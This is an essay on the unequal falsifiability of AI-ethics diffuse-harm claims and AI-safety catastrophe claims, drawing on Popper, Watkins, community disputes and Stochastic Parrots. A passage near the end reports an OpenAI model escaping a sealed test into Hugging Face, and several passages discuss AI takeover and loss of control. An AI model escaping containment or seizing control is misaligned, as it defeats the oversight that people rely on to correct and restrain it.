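# Unequal falsifiability of diffuse-harm claims and catastrophe claims in AI risk arguments

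## Two communities and two kinds of warning about AI

People who warn about artificial intelligence make two broad kinds of claim. Some say that AI systems are already hurting people in many places, through biased decisions, lost pay or false information. Others say that more capable systems may cause a single catastrophe, in the extreme case human extinction. Examples of scattered harm appear constantly, but it may take decades to find out whether a warning of extinction was right. A simple count of who has been right therefore favours the people who warn about scattered harm, whatever the merits of either case.

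Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, warned of diffuse harms when she commented on the Trump administration's AI action plan. She said that the rollout of AI is pushing down wages, devaluing people's work and damaging the environment and the health of communities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, warned of catastrophe in September 2026, when he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

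West's claim about wages is hard to disprove because she didn't say how much they fall, in which occupation or country, or when. If an economist found that average pay rose in a country that adopted AI quickly, West could reply that some group of workers there earned less, which is enough on the weakest reading of her sentence. A stronger reading is that AI holds average wages below the level they would otherwise reach. That could turn out to be wrong, but testing it would require a number and a comparison, which few people supply in a comment to the press.

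Hubinger gave a probability and a deadline, but his estimate is still hard to refute. He puts the chance of extinction by September 2036 at a little over 10%, which leaves survival at a little under 90%, so survival would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Extinction would be strong evidence for it, but nobody would be alive to assess that evidence.

The two warnings differ in what the speaker fears and in how precisely the speaker states it, and each difference needs its own terms. A *diffuse-harm claim* is a claim that AI is causing or will cause harm spread over many people or events, such as West's claim about wages. A *catastrophe claim* is a claim that AI will or may cause a single outcome above a high threshold, such as the human extinction Hubinger warns about, or a permanent loss of human control. An *open-ended claim*, such as "algorithms discriminate", has no stated size,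 place or deadline, so any instance makes it true and no observation makes it false. A *threshold claim* is true only if a stated quantity passes a stated level, for example "AI will cut the median pay of American call-centre staff by 5% before 2028". This example is also a diffuse-harm claim, and economists could check it, though they would have some trouble separating AI's effect on pay from other causes. Catastrophe claims always contain a threshold, but if the speaker gives neither a date nor a probability, a decade without a catastrophe is no evidence that the claim is false.

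### AI ethics and AI safety

Diffuse-harm claims come mostly from researchers and advocates in *AI ethics*, and catastrophe claims mostly from those in *AI safety*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that he had thought the two names were more or less synonyms until a few months earlier, when he learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) recounts this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers Aaronson's joke exaggerated but closer to the truth than one might wish.

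Häggström attributes the difference mostly to emphasis. AI safety researchers ask what happens once AI systems become capable enough to rival humanity for control, and how to avoid a takeover by systems whose goals clash with human values. AI ethics researchers concentrate on problems with technology already in use, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, threats to privacy and intellectual property, and the energy that training consumes. Häggström, a mathematician by background, says he has taught AI ethics but that his sympathies and his research are on the safety side.

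The communities also have different intellectual origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a strong later influence from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. These origins affect how each community explains the damage a system does. Safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that the system has absorbed an old inequality and is spreading it.

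Most published work on AI ethics and safety is less dramatic than the public argument, and the extinction warnings that reach newspapers do not represent what AI safety researchers mostly study. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, compares 1,770 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers sorted every paper by the risks in its title and abstract. Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions. Safety papers dealt most often with badly specified systems: poor modelling choices, models fitted too closely to one dataset, and unreliable benchmarks. Weapons development and political destabilisation made up part of one category among several. Researchers in both fields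 worried about weak governance and systems that nobody can interpret.

How separate the two communities appear depends on the measure. Roytburg and Miller labelled 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their keywords and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same camp. They also classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as "mixed". That figure probably exaggerates how many researchers work in both fields, because a single keyword from the other camp's list makes a paper and its author mixed, and people who publish more have more chances to use one. The 83.1% measures only co-authorship, and researchers may read and use work by people they never write with.

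Other examples also suggest that the boundary between the two communities is loose. In 2023 the executive committee of FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, published a statement on the harms of AI. Its signers included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI safety, and David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Haydn Belfield, who have all worked on catastrophic risk. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch concentrates on current harms but says it also takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus of debate.

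### The dispute over attention and money

Both communities want AI to do less damage, but they are hostile to each other. Häggström attributes this mainly to competition, real or perceived, for attention and resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the same struggle and list public attention, preparedness and funding among the scarce goods. Critics on the ethics side argue that talk of extinction takes headlines, grants and officials' time away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call this objection the "distraction argument".

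The complaint became prominent in 2023, after one open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months and another called extinction risk a global priority. Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of language models, responded to the pause letter by pointing to harms already occurring. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debate handles risk, quotes the editors of *Nature*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes the case in its title. In the AI Now Institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates genuine safety concerns from extinction claims that the institute considers unsubstantiated.

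In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe stereotyped versions of each side's complaints, then argue against the stereotypes. In these stereotypes, ethics researchers complain that safety researchers attach probabilities to disasters without evidence, come from a narrow and privileged set of backgrounds, and give companies a flattering story about how powerful their products are. Safety researchers complain that ethics researchers dismiss loss of control without a sound argument and resort to insults. They also fear that working only on algorithmic harms may do nothing to prevent a much larger disaster.

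Bristow and colleagues find an underlying disagreement about a fact. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. The two groups also differ over whether to prioritize protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, or helping those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues also identify security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and several other groups who fit neither camp.

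Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected to find them on both sides. He is a partisan, and his finding covers only calls for silence. Bristow and colleagues record slights against the ethics side, such as the dismissal of work on bias as "pet issues".

Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns is an empirical question, and Häggström describes two possibilities. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, any attention that AI safety gains comes at the expense of AI ethics. If alarm about extinction makes people care more about the dangers of AI in general, AI ethics may gain attention as well. He cites a study by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of 2023, though too much else happened that year to identify the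 cause.

The best experimental evidence on the distraction argument comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely. In one experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in a larger experiment. These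 results are good evidence against the claim that such warnings distract readers, but foundations and ministries divide their budgets through other processes, which the experiments did not test.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people have handled the quarrel. In *radical confrontation*, each side tries to discredit the other. In *disengagement*, researchers decline to discuss the tension and continue their technical work. In *compartmentalized coexistence*, the two sides share conferences and panels but talk past one another. In *critical bridging*, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, people map their disagreements openly and collaborate where their problems overlap. A tally of who has been right is easy to use for confrontation, but it could also help with bridging if the two sides first agree on what counts as having been right.

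### Why people ask who has been right

Few outsiders can check the arguments themselves. A legislator cannot easily judge whether a training method will produce deceptive systems, or whether a fairness metric captures discrimination in lending. Asking experts helps only a little, because they disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even some specialists are sceptical of research on catastrophic risk and that the online debate has begun to turn tribal. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, cited by Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, while a large minority put the chance lower.

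So outsiders rely on the credibility of the people giving the warnings, and people in the debate encourage them to. The FAccT committee wrote that its community's research "has long anticipated harmful impacts of AI systems". Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, argues that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. (This is evidence that they are sincere, not that they are correct.) In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the sceptic Ball (2026) faults people in the AI industry for getting most of their predictions wrong.

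All of these are appeals to a *track record*, meaning a person's or group's past forecasts and how they turned out. Evaluating such an appeal requires three more terms. A claim *resolves* when people on both sides accept a verdict that it is true or false. For example, "American unemployment will pass 6% before 2028" resolves when the statistics office publishes its figures.

The *base rate* is how often claims of a certain kind come true, regardless of who makes them. If nearly every new workplace technology puts somebody out of work, then the prediction "AI will put somebody out of work" was almost certain to come true, and whoever made it deserves little credit for foresight.

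The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another, and it measures how strongly the observation favours the first. On Hubinger's estimate, treated as exactly 10%, survival until 2036 has a probability of 0.9. If AI poses no such danger, the probability is about 1. The ratio is therefore 1 / 0.9, or roughly 1.1, in favour of the sceptic. After ten years of survival, someone who began with even odds between the two views would have odds of about 53 to 47 in the sceptic's favour.

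### Precise and vague claims on both sides

Open-ended claims and dated forecasts of disaster do not divide neatly between AI ethics and AI safety, so one cannot correct a whole community's scores at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics researchers working on fairness metrics, benchmarks, algorithmic audits and measurements of AI's energy use. An auditor who reports, say, that a hiring tool rejects qualified women eight percentage points more often than qualified men has made a claim about a diffuse harm that another team could refute by repeating the audit.

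Vague claims are just as easy to find on the safety side. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, publicised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, it warned that a rush toward such systems without safeguards "could have catastrophic consequences", but gave no date or probability. Its list of concerns mixed diffuse harms, such as economic displacement and lost civil liberties, with the possibility of extinction. The 2023 extinction statement contains no number either. Its signers asked governments to treat the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is advice and so cannot turn out to be true or false. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, director Dan Hendrycks also named misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment as immediate risks, without giving a size or deadline for any of them.

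## Why open-ended harm claims come true and catastrophe claims stay open

The claim that AI harms somebody has the same logical form as the claim that AI will one day cause a catastrophe, but only the first has a steady supply of examples. Much of this logic comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934.

Popper wanted to know what separates science from theories that only sound scientific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he came to think that the pioneers of psychoanalysis had worded their theories so that evidence could only confirm them. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, had consequences physicists could test, and it would have failed if those had turned out false.

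### "There is" and "all"

One white raven refutes the sentence "All ravens are black" and proves its denial, "There is a raven that is not black". No number of black ravens can settle either sentence, because a raven nobody has seen may be white. Observers can therefore falsify an "all" statement but never verify it, and the reverse is true of a "there is" statement. This rule assumes an infinite number of things to check, as *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986) makes explicit. If the two sentences were only about twelve ravens on an island, somebody could look at all twelve and settle both.

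Most everyday "there is" statements can be refuted. The philosopher Watkins explained in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) that this is because the speaker or the context supplies a place and a time. A search of the room can refute a woman who cries "There's a man in my room!", but "A man exists" specifies no place or time to search. Watkins uses mermaids to illustrate the cases in between. If a mermaid lives in some region and a searcher covers all of it, the chance of seeing her is 1. If the searcher can cover only a random tenth, the chance is 0.1. The chance keeps shrinking as the region grows, and once the region has no boundary, a failed search is no evidence against the claim that a mermaid exists.

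The mermaid arithmetic also applies to forecasts, because the region searched can be a period of time. If someone predicts an AI catastrophe within a stated period and thinks it equally likely in every year, then after ten years without one, observers have searched all of a ten-year period, a tenth of a hundred-year period, and a negligible part of an endless one. Watkins makes the same point about medicine. If researchers search hard for a cure for three years and fail, they have refuted the claim that three years of hard research would uncover one. Watkins compares the faith of someone who still believes after every failure that a cure exists somewhere to certain Christians' belief in a Second Coming.

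Watkins also examined statements that combine the two forms, such as "For every metal there is a melting point", which he called *all-and-some* statements. Heating tungsten to 3,000°C without melting it doesn't refute this claim, because tungsten's melting point may be higher (it is about 3,400°C). Melting one metal after another doesn't prove the claim for all metals either. So observers can neither verify nor falsify such a statement unless the speaker tells them where to look. "Everybody has a mother" does tell them, since a biographer can trace a person back to birth and look for the umbilical cord. Even a lifetime of failed searching doesn't refute "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", because the soul-mate may be in a place the person never looked.

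Either side of the AI debate can easily write all-and-some sentences, such as "Every hiring algorithm disadvantages some group" and "Every safeguard has some way around it". An auditor who checks ten groups and finds no gap hasn't refuted the first sentence, because the algorithm may disadvantage an eleventh. Similarly, a safeguard that has withstood a thousand attacks may still fail against the next. The first sentence becomes testable once the speaker lists the groups and the size of the gap, and the second once the speaker says how skilled the attackers are and how long they may try.

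### What a referee could write down

"AI harms someone" and "AI will one day cause a catastrophe" are both claims that at least one instance exists, either a person whom AI harms or a future date on which AI causes a catastrophe. Anyone who rejects the second claim merely because no observation could refute it should, to be consistent, reject the first as well.

Open-ended harm claims are easy to verify because instances of harm are common and people survive to record them. An event that would verify a catastrophe claim is much rarer and might leave nobody alive to record it.

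The claim "AI will harm someone" stays open until the first victim appears, and then people can confirm it. No one can ever refute it, because it has no deadline. The claim "AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2035" does have a deadline, so anyone alive on 1 January 2036 can refute it. No one can ever confirm it, because extinction would leave nobody to do so. Without a date, an extinction claim can't be refuted either, so it stays open for as long as there are people to assess it.

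As a result, a record of past predictions will increasingly show undated harm claims coming true and dated extinction claims failing. Anyone alive to check after ten extinction deadlines will have seen ten failed predictions, whether there was never any danger or people were lucky. Those failures are still some evidence for the sceptic, just as survival until 2036 would slightly favour Hubinger's critics.

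Permanent loss of human control is harder to score for another reason. People could survive it, but they could never confirm that it was permanent, because even a century after a takeover humans might still regain control. The undated claim is that after some moment humans are never again in control. This denies an all-and-some statement, that every moment is followed by some later moment at which humans are in control, and Watkins points out that observers can neither verify nor falsify such denials. If the claim has a deadline, it can be falsified by humans plainly being in charge on that day, but no observation then or later could verify it.

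### Ten thousand chances to do harm

The probability that a "there is" claim comes true depends on both the number of chances and the danger of each. Suppose each deployment of an AI system independently has a probability *p* of harming someone. The probability that *n* deployments all do no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per deployment and 10,000 deployments, the probability that none does harm is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. "Some deployment does harm" is then about 99.995% probable. "More than 1% of deployments do harm" would require at least 101 harmful ones. The expected number is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so this claim is almost certainly false. The gap between the two claims widens as the number of deployments grows:

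| Deployments | Probability that some deployment does harm | Probability that more than 1% do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | less than 1 in 10^60 |

The risk per deployment is the same in every row, so a single confirmed case is weak evidence of how dangerous a widely used system is. If the true risk were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, at least one harmful case among 10,000 deployments would be practically certain instead of 99.995% probable. The likelihood ratio is about 1.00005, which is no help in choosing between the two rates. A count of harmful deployments would distinguish them, since we would expect about 1,000 at the higher rate and about 10 at the lower.

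Independence is a strong assumption, because many companies build on the same few models and one flaw can affect them all. In an extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a flaw in a shared model causes a tenth of all deployments to do harm, and a 99% chance that none do. The average risk per deployment is still 1 in 1,000, but both claims now have a probability of about 1%. When failures occur together like this, a diffuse harm starts to behave like a catastrophe, with a small chance of widespread harm and a large chance of none.

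The same formula applies to "AI will one day cause a catastrophe", with years in place of deployments. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 every year, the claim would have about a 5% chance of coming true within 50 years. It would take 10,000 years to reach the 99.995% that the harm claim reaches with 10,000 deployments. If the yearly chance fell fast enough, perhaps because engineers learned to control the systems, the total probability might never get close to 100%.

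### Changing the wording and the subject separately

The verdicts could differ because of subject matter, if present harms are real and catastrophes are speculation, or because of how the claims are worded. The table below varies subject and wording separately. A catastrophe claim always includes a size, so an open-ended one here is one that has no date. The table covers only catastrophes that leave survivors.

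| | Diffuse harm | Catastrophe with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "AI discriminates against job applicants." The referee can write: true or pending. | "AI will one day cause a disaster that kills a million people." The referee can write: true or pending. |
| Threshold, with a date | "In 2027, AI tools will wrongly reject more than 1% of qualified applicants to the British civil service." After the deadline, the referee can write: true or false. | "Before 2031, AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people." After the deadline, the referee can write: true or false. |

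A claim's wording determines which verdicts are available, since these are the same across each row and differ between the rows. Its subject determines how long the referee is likely to wait, and the claim in the top left cell required no wait. The subject removes a verdict only when the disaster kills everyone, because then nobody can write "true" in either catastrophe cell. People would still argue about the claims in the bottom row, for instance over which applicants were qualified or whether AI really caused a pandemic, but both sides could agree in advance on how to settle those arguments.

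Vague wording also makes a warning less useful. Watkins gives the example of a coastguard who telephones only to report "Ships in distress exist!" A lifeboat crew needs to know where the ship is, and a coastguard who gives a position can be wrong about it.

### The dispute over whether falsifiability is symmetric

Some people in AI safety deny that this logic counts against catastrophe claims in particular. A long argument about this began in May 2024 on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) had announced that its objective was to shut down the development of advanced AI, which several of its researchers think will probably kill everyone. In the comments on the forum's copy, Matthew Barnett, a critic of the institute, wrote that its theories of doom appear unfalsifiable.

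Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied in the same thread that falsifiability is "a symmetric two-place relation". He meant that people can test a theory only against a rival. If two theories predict the same observations, no evidence will favour either, and neither is more falsifiable than the other. Kokotajlo thinks critics who argue "X is unfalsifiable, therefore not-X" are often misusing the concept. In his view, they should instead say that they prefer not-X on other grounds and don't expect any evidence to change their minds.

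Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied by comparing the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. If Jesus comes tomorrow, the second theory is false. If he doesn't, Randall argued, neither theory is falsified or confirmed. Only the second theory can be falsified within a finite period, which is the same asymmetry Popper described.

Kokotajlo replied that a believer presumably gives some probability to seeing Jesus tomorrow, while an unbeliever gives practically none. Each day without seeing him is therefore slight evidence against the belief, and enough such days would refute it or come close. Randall attributed the disagreement to definitions. He was using the ordinary definition, on which a theory is falsifiable if an observation could logically contradict it. Kokotajlo objected that mainstream cosmology would fail that test. Its theories allow a tiny probability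 that a brain with any given experiences forms by chance in empty space, so strictly speaking no experience contradicts them. Randall answered that cosmologists assume they are not such brains, and that observations can contradict their theories given that assumption.

Philosophers argued about a version of this in the 1950s. Carl Hempel counted "Every substance is soluble in some solvent" as a scientific hypothesis because he thought observations could support it or count against it, even though none could contradict it. Watkins replied that failing to dissolve a substance doesn't count against the hypothesis at all, since someone may find a solvent later.

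Randall is right about the bare sentence "Jesus will come again", which is compatible with any number of days on which he doesn't come. Kokotajlo is right about a person who believes the sentence and has some idea of when it will come true. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so nobody can spread them evenly over infinitely many days, and most of the probability must fall before some date. If a believer fixes the probabilities in advance and that date passes without the event, most of the probability went to dates that turned out to be wrong. A believer who never states them can keep postponing the event. An uneventful year therefore counts against a catastrophe claim to the extent that the speaker has said when the catastrophe is likely.

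### What MIRI said an AI could do

To show what he meant by an unfalsifiable prediction, Randall turned to the institute's first blog post, MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He chose the first post to avoid picking one that suited his case. In it, Yudkowsky argued that people underrate intelligence because they associate it with chess players and professors, when the same faculty cured smallpox and put footprints on the Moon. Randall drew from the post the hypothesis that intelligence is powerful, along with a list of things an AI can do:

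- do interesting things over the internet without a robot body
- get money
- be charismatic
- send a ship to Mars
- invent a grand unified theory of physics
- prove the Riemann hypothesis
- cure obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity

The word "can" is Randall's. Yudkowsky had listed the proof as one of several marvels and wrote that they sound wrong to people when someone promises them all together.

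Randall judged that the predictions had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable from the start. Each item on the list is a claim that some possible machine has a certain trait. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had lacked charisma in 2025, that would not have refuted "an AI can be charismatic", because some other AI might have had it.

One of the more extravagant items came true in November 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). He released the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. By the next day, more than 175,000 modules of the code had passed formal checks,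 including checks by two independent verifiers (Radar Digital, *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). That day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, also certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks by an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed it as well.

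The referee's entry for "an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis" went from pending to true after nineteen years in which nothing could have made it false. (A strict referee might ask whether a proof by an AI and a mathematician working together counts, which the claim doesn't specify.) The claim would have been false with a deadline of 2020, but a remark from July 2025 suggests it would have been an impressive forecast with a deadline of 2026. An AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." Litt allowed that some of the obstacles might soon disappear, so he wasn't predicting failure, but he saw no clear sign of a proof that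 was sixteen months away.

Yudkowsky still deserves some credit, because in Randall's judgement the claims were not widely accepted in 2007. Anyone who said then that no machine could ever prove such a theorem was making an "all" statement, which the proof has refuted. The proof gives much less support to the claim that AI will kill everyone. Randall calls the power of intelligence a necessary precondition of that theory, since a weak AI could not kill everyone, but a machine that can prove theorems need not be dangerous.

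### Predictions of decline and predictions of apocalypse

*The Doomers Were Right*, an essay posted on LessWrong in October 2025, argues that many people who warned against inventions and social changes long before AI were correct by their own standards, even though the world did not end. People no longer recite poetry as they once did, sing together for entertainment or roam alone as children, and the ancients would probably think modern lives poorer for it.

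One commenter objected that the essay had chosen its examples selectively. Doomers, the commenter wrote, had also wrongly predicted the Rapture (as recently as the month before), mass death from the Y2K bug, and legal bestiality as a result of gay marriage. The commenter said somebody would have to collect unbiased data to find out how reliable such warnings are.

Another commenter thought the essay had mixed up two groups: people who predict moral decline, who often turn out to be technically correct, and people who predict an apocalypse, who have never yet been right in modern times. The commenter added that some fears of apocalypse are still rational, such as the fear of nuclear war. Warnings of extinction from AI are predictions of apocalypse, so the essay's examples, which all concern decline, are not evidence about them.

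Much of this difference in track records would appear even if neither group had any foresight, because a "there is" claim needs only one example to come true. Some custom that somebody valued is always disappearing, so an open-ended prediction of decline is soon confirmed. A prediction that the Rapture will happen on a particular date fails when that date passes without it. The prediction about gay marriage was also a warning of moral decline, but it could fail too because it named a particular law that would follow.

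Y2K was a threatened catastrophe that engineers could investigate in advance. Many programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. As one commenter pointed out, an engineer could often set a computer's clock to the last second of 1999 and watch what broke. It is harder to judge whether the warning was right. Several commenters argued that little went wrong because programmers had spent years repairing the code. Another had heard that countries which made little effort also had few problems. Someone replied that those countries had fewer computers, or used software that Americans and Europeans had already fixed. If the repairs did prevent a disaster, it would be a mistake to judge the warning false because no disaster happened.

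## The view that documented harms give AI ethics the better record

Programmers can still argue about what Y2K would have done without the repairs. Many AI ethics researchers think their own warnings avoid this problem because the harms have already happened and some of the victims can be identified. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter. Gebru had already co-written a well-known paper that, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), showed that such software identifies women and people of colour less accurately.

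Language software has produced similar cases. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Mistranslations like this can cause harm because they read fluently, so a reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell that anything is wrong.

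Defenders of AI ethics cite cases like these to argue that their community has earned credibility. Its members described the harms and their causes while companies ignored or denied them. Officials can inspect such a harm, order a repair and check whether it worked. On this view, a warning that officials can check today deserves more weight than one that nobody can check.

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell took this position in March 2023, after the pause letter cited their paper. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had suggested in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”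 letter*, from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Speaking from the ethics side, she also complained that the letter's threshold for a pause was vague, because it was unclear which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

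The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post received more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger supported Coxon by giving his estimate of more than 10%. Ball replied within days that the real dangers include fraud, AI-generated child pornography, violations of artists' copyright, and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cited the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks talk of existential threats may obscure such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

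When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a sealed test and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball prefers the explanation from computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's security. Its engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Like Gebru and her co-authors, Ball holds the people who run the system responsible, and a regulator can take action against those people.

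This is a good argument for paying auditors and inspectors but a weaker one for dismissing Coxon, because being able to check one harm doesn't make another smaller or less likely.

### Where Marcus and Ball differ from AI ethics researchers

Some prominent critics of extinction warnings disagree with AI ethics researchers about AI itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, said in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023) that extinction didn't worry him much for now, "because the scenarios are not that concrete". A more concrete scenario might change his mind. In the Taipei Times (2023) version of the interview, he imagined people using AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating to nuclear war. He wouldn't say whether events like these could lead to extinction. Marcus had also signed the pause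 letter that Gebru and Bender attacked.

His more immediate fear was for democracy. He predicted that whoever was better at spreading disinformation would win elections, but he named no country, date or margin, so his own diffuse-harm claim was open-ended.

Bender's objection is more basic. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term "artificial intelligence" "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies" and has been a marketing device since researchers coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s. In her view, protein-folding programs, chess engines and chatbots have little in common. A more detailed extinction scenario would not answer her objection, because she doubts that AI is a single thing whose power could keep growing.

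Ball, a science writer, is less sweeping. He treats AI as a useful tool that also produces a lot of rubbish, and he believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He doubts that the warnings are purely cynical marketing, but he objects that Hubinger's figure "seems plucked out of thin air". Duran (2026) asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power, in the introduction to a podcast interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

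In October Ball moved closer to Bender. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the real answer to Coxon is about framing, not probabilities. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and objects to journalists' assumption that the people who build a technology know best what it will do.

### What Bender and Gebru claimed in 2021

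*Stochastic Parrots* is a good test of the record because it is famous and its wording is fixed. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with Gebru and Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google. It discusses language models, which are programs trained to predict words from the surrounding text. The largest model it lists has about 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to*, reports that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. She left the company that December. She says Google forced her out, but the company treated her departure as a resignation. The paper appeared the following March.

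In June 2026 the user thdr shared an article called *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Other users identified it as a Tumblr post, and one thought the text might have first appeared in May on an account that X later suspended.

The article listed five warnings:

- Models would seem fluent without understanding language.
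- They would amplify bias.
- They would harm the environment.
- Their training data would be too large to audit.
- They would concentrate linguistic and cultural power in a few companies.

One commenter objected that the article presented risks as predictions, and gave the example of "model collapse", in which models deteriorate by training on other models' output. Bender and colleagues had said that models might pass stereotypes to their successors in this way, but they didn't predict a collapse.

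The original wording bears the commenter out. Only one of the paper's main claims is a plain prediction:

| Subject | Wording in 2021 | Kind of claim | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | "the first consideration should be the environmental cost" | Value judgement, supported by estimates | For the estimates: lower measured emissions, or total energy use falling as models grew |
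| Encoded bias | Models "will reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input" | Prediction | Audits finding the output less biased than the training text |
| Undocumentable data | Datasets "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc" | Possibility | Somebody documenting a web-scale dataset after collecting it |
| People misled by fluent text | Reading meaning into such text "can mislead" researchers and the public | Possibility | Almost nobody mistaking a chatbot for a mind |
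| No understanding | "no actual language understanding is taking place" | Statement of fact | Models still succeeding after testers removed superficial cues |
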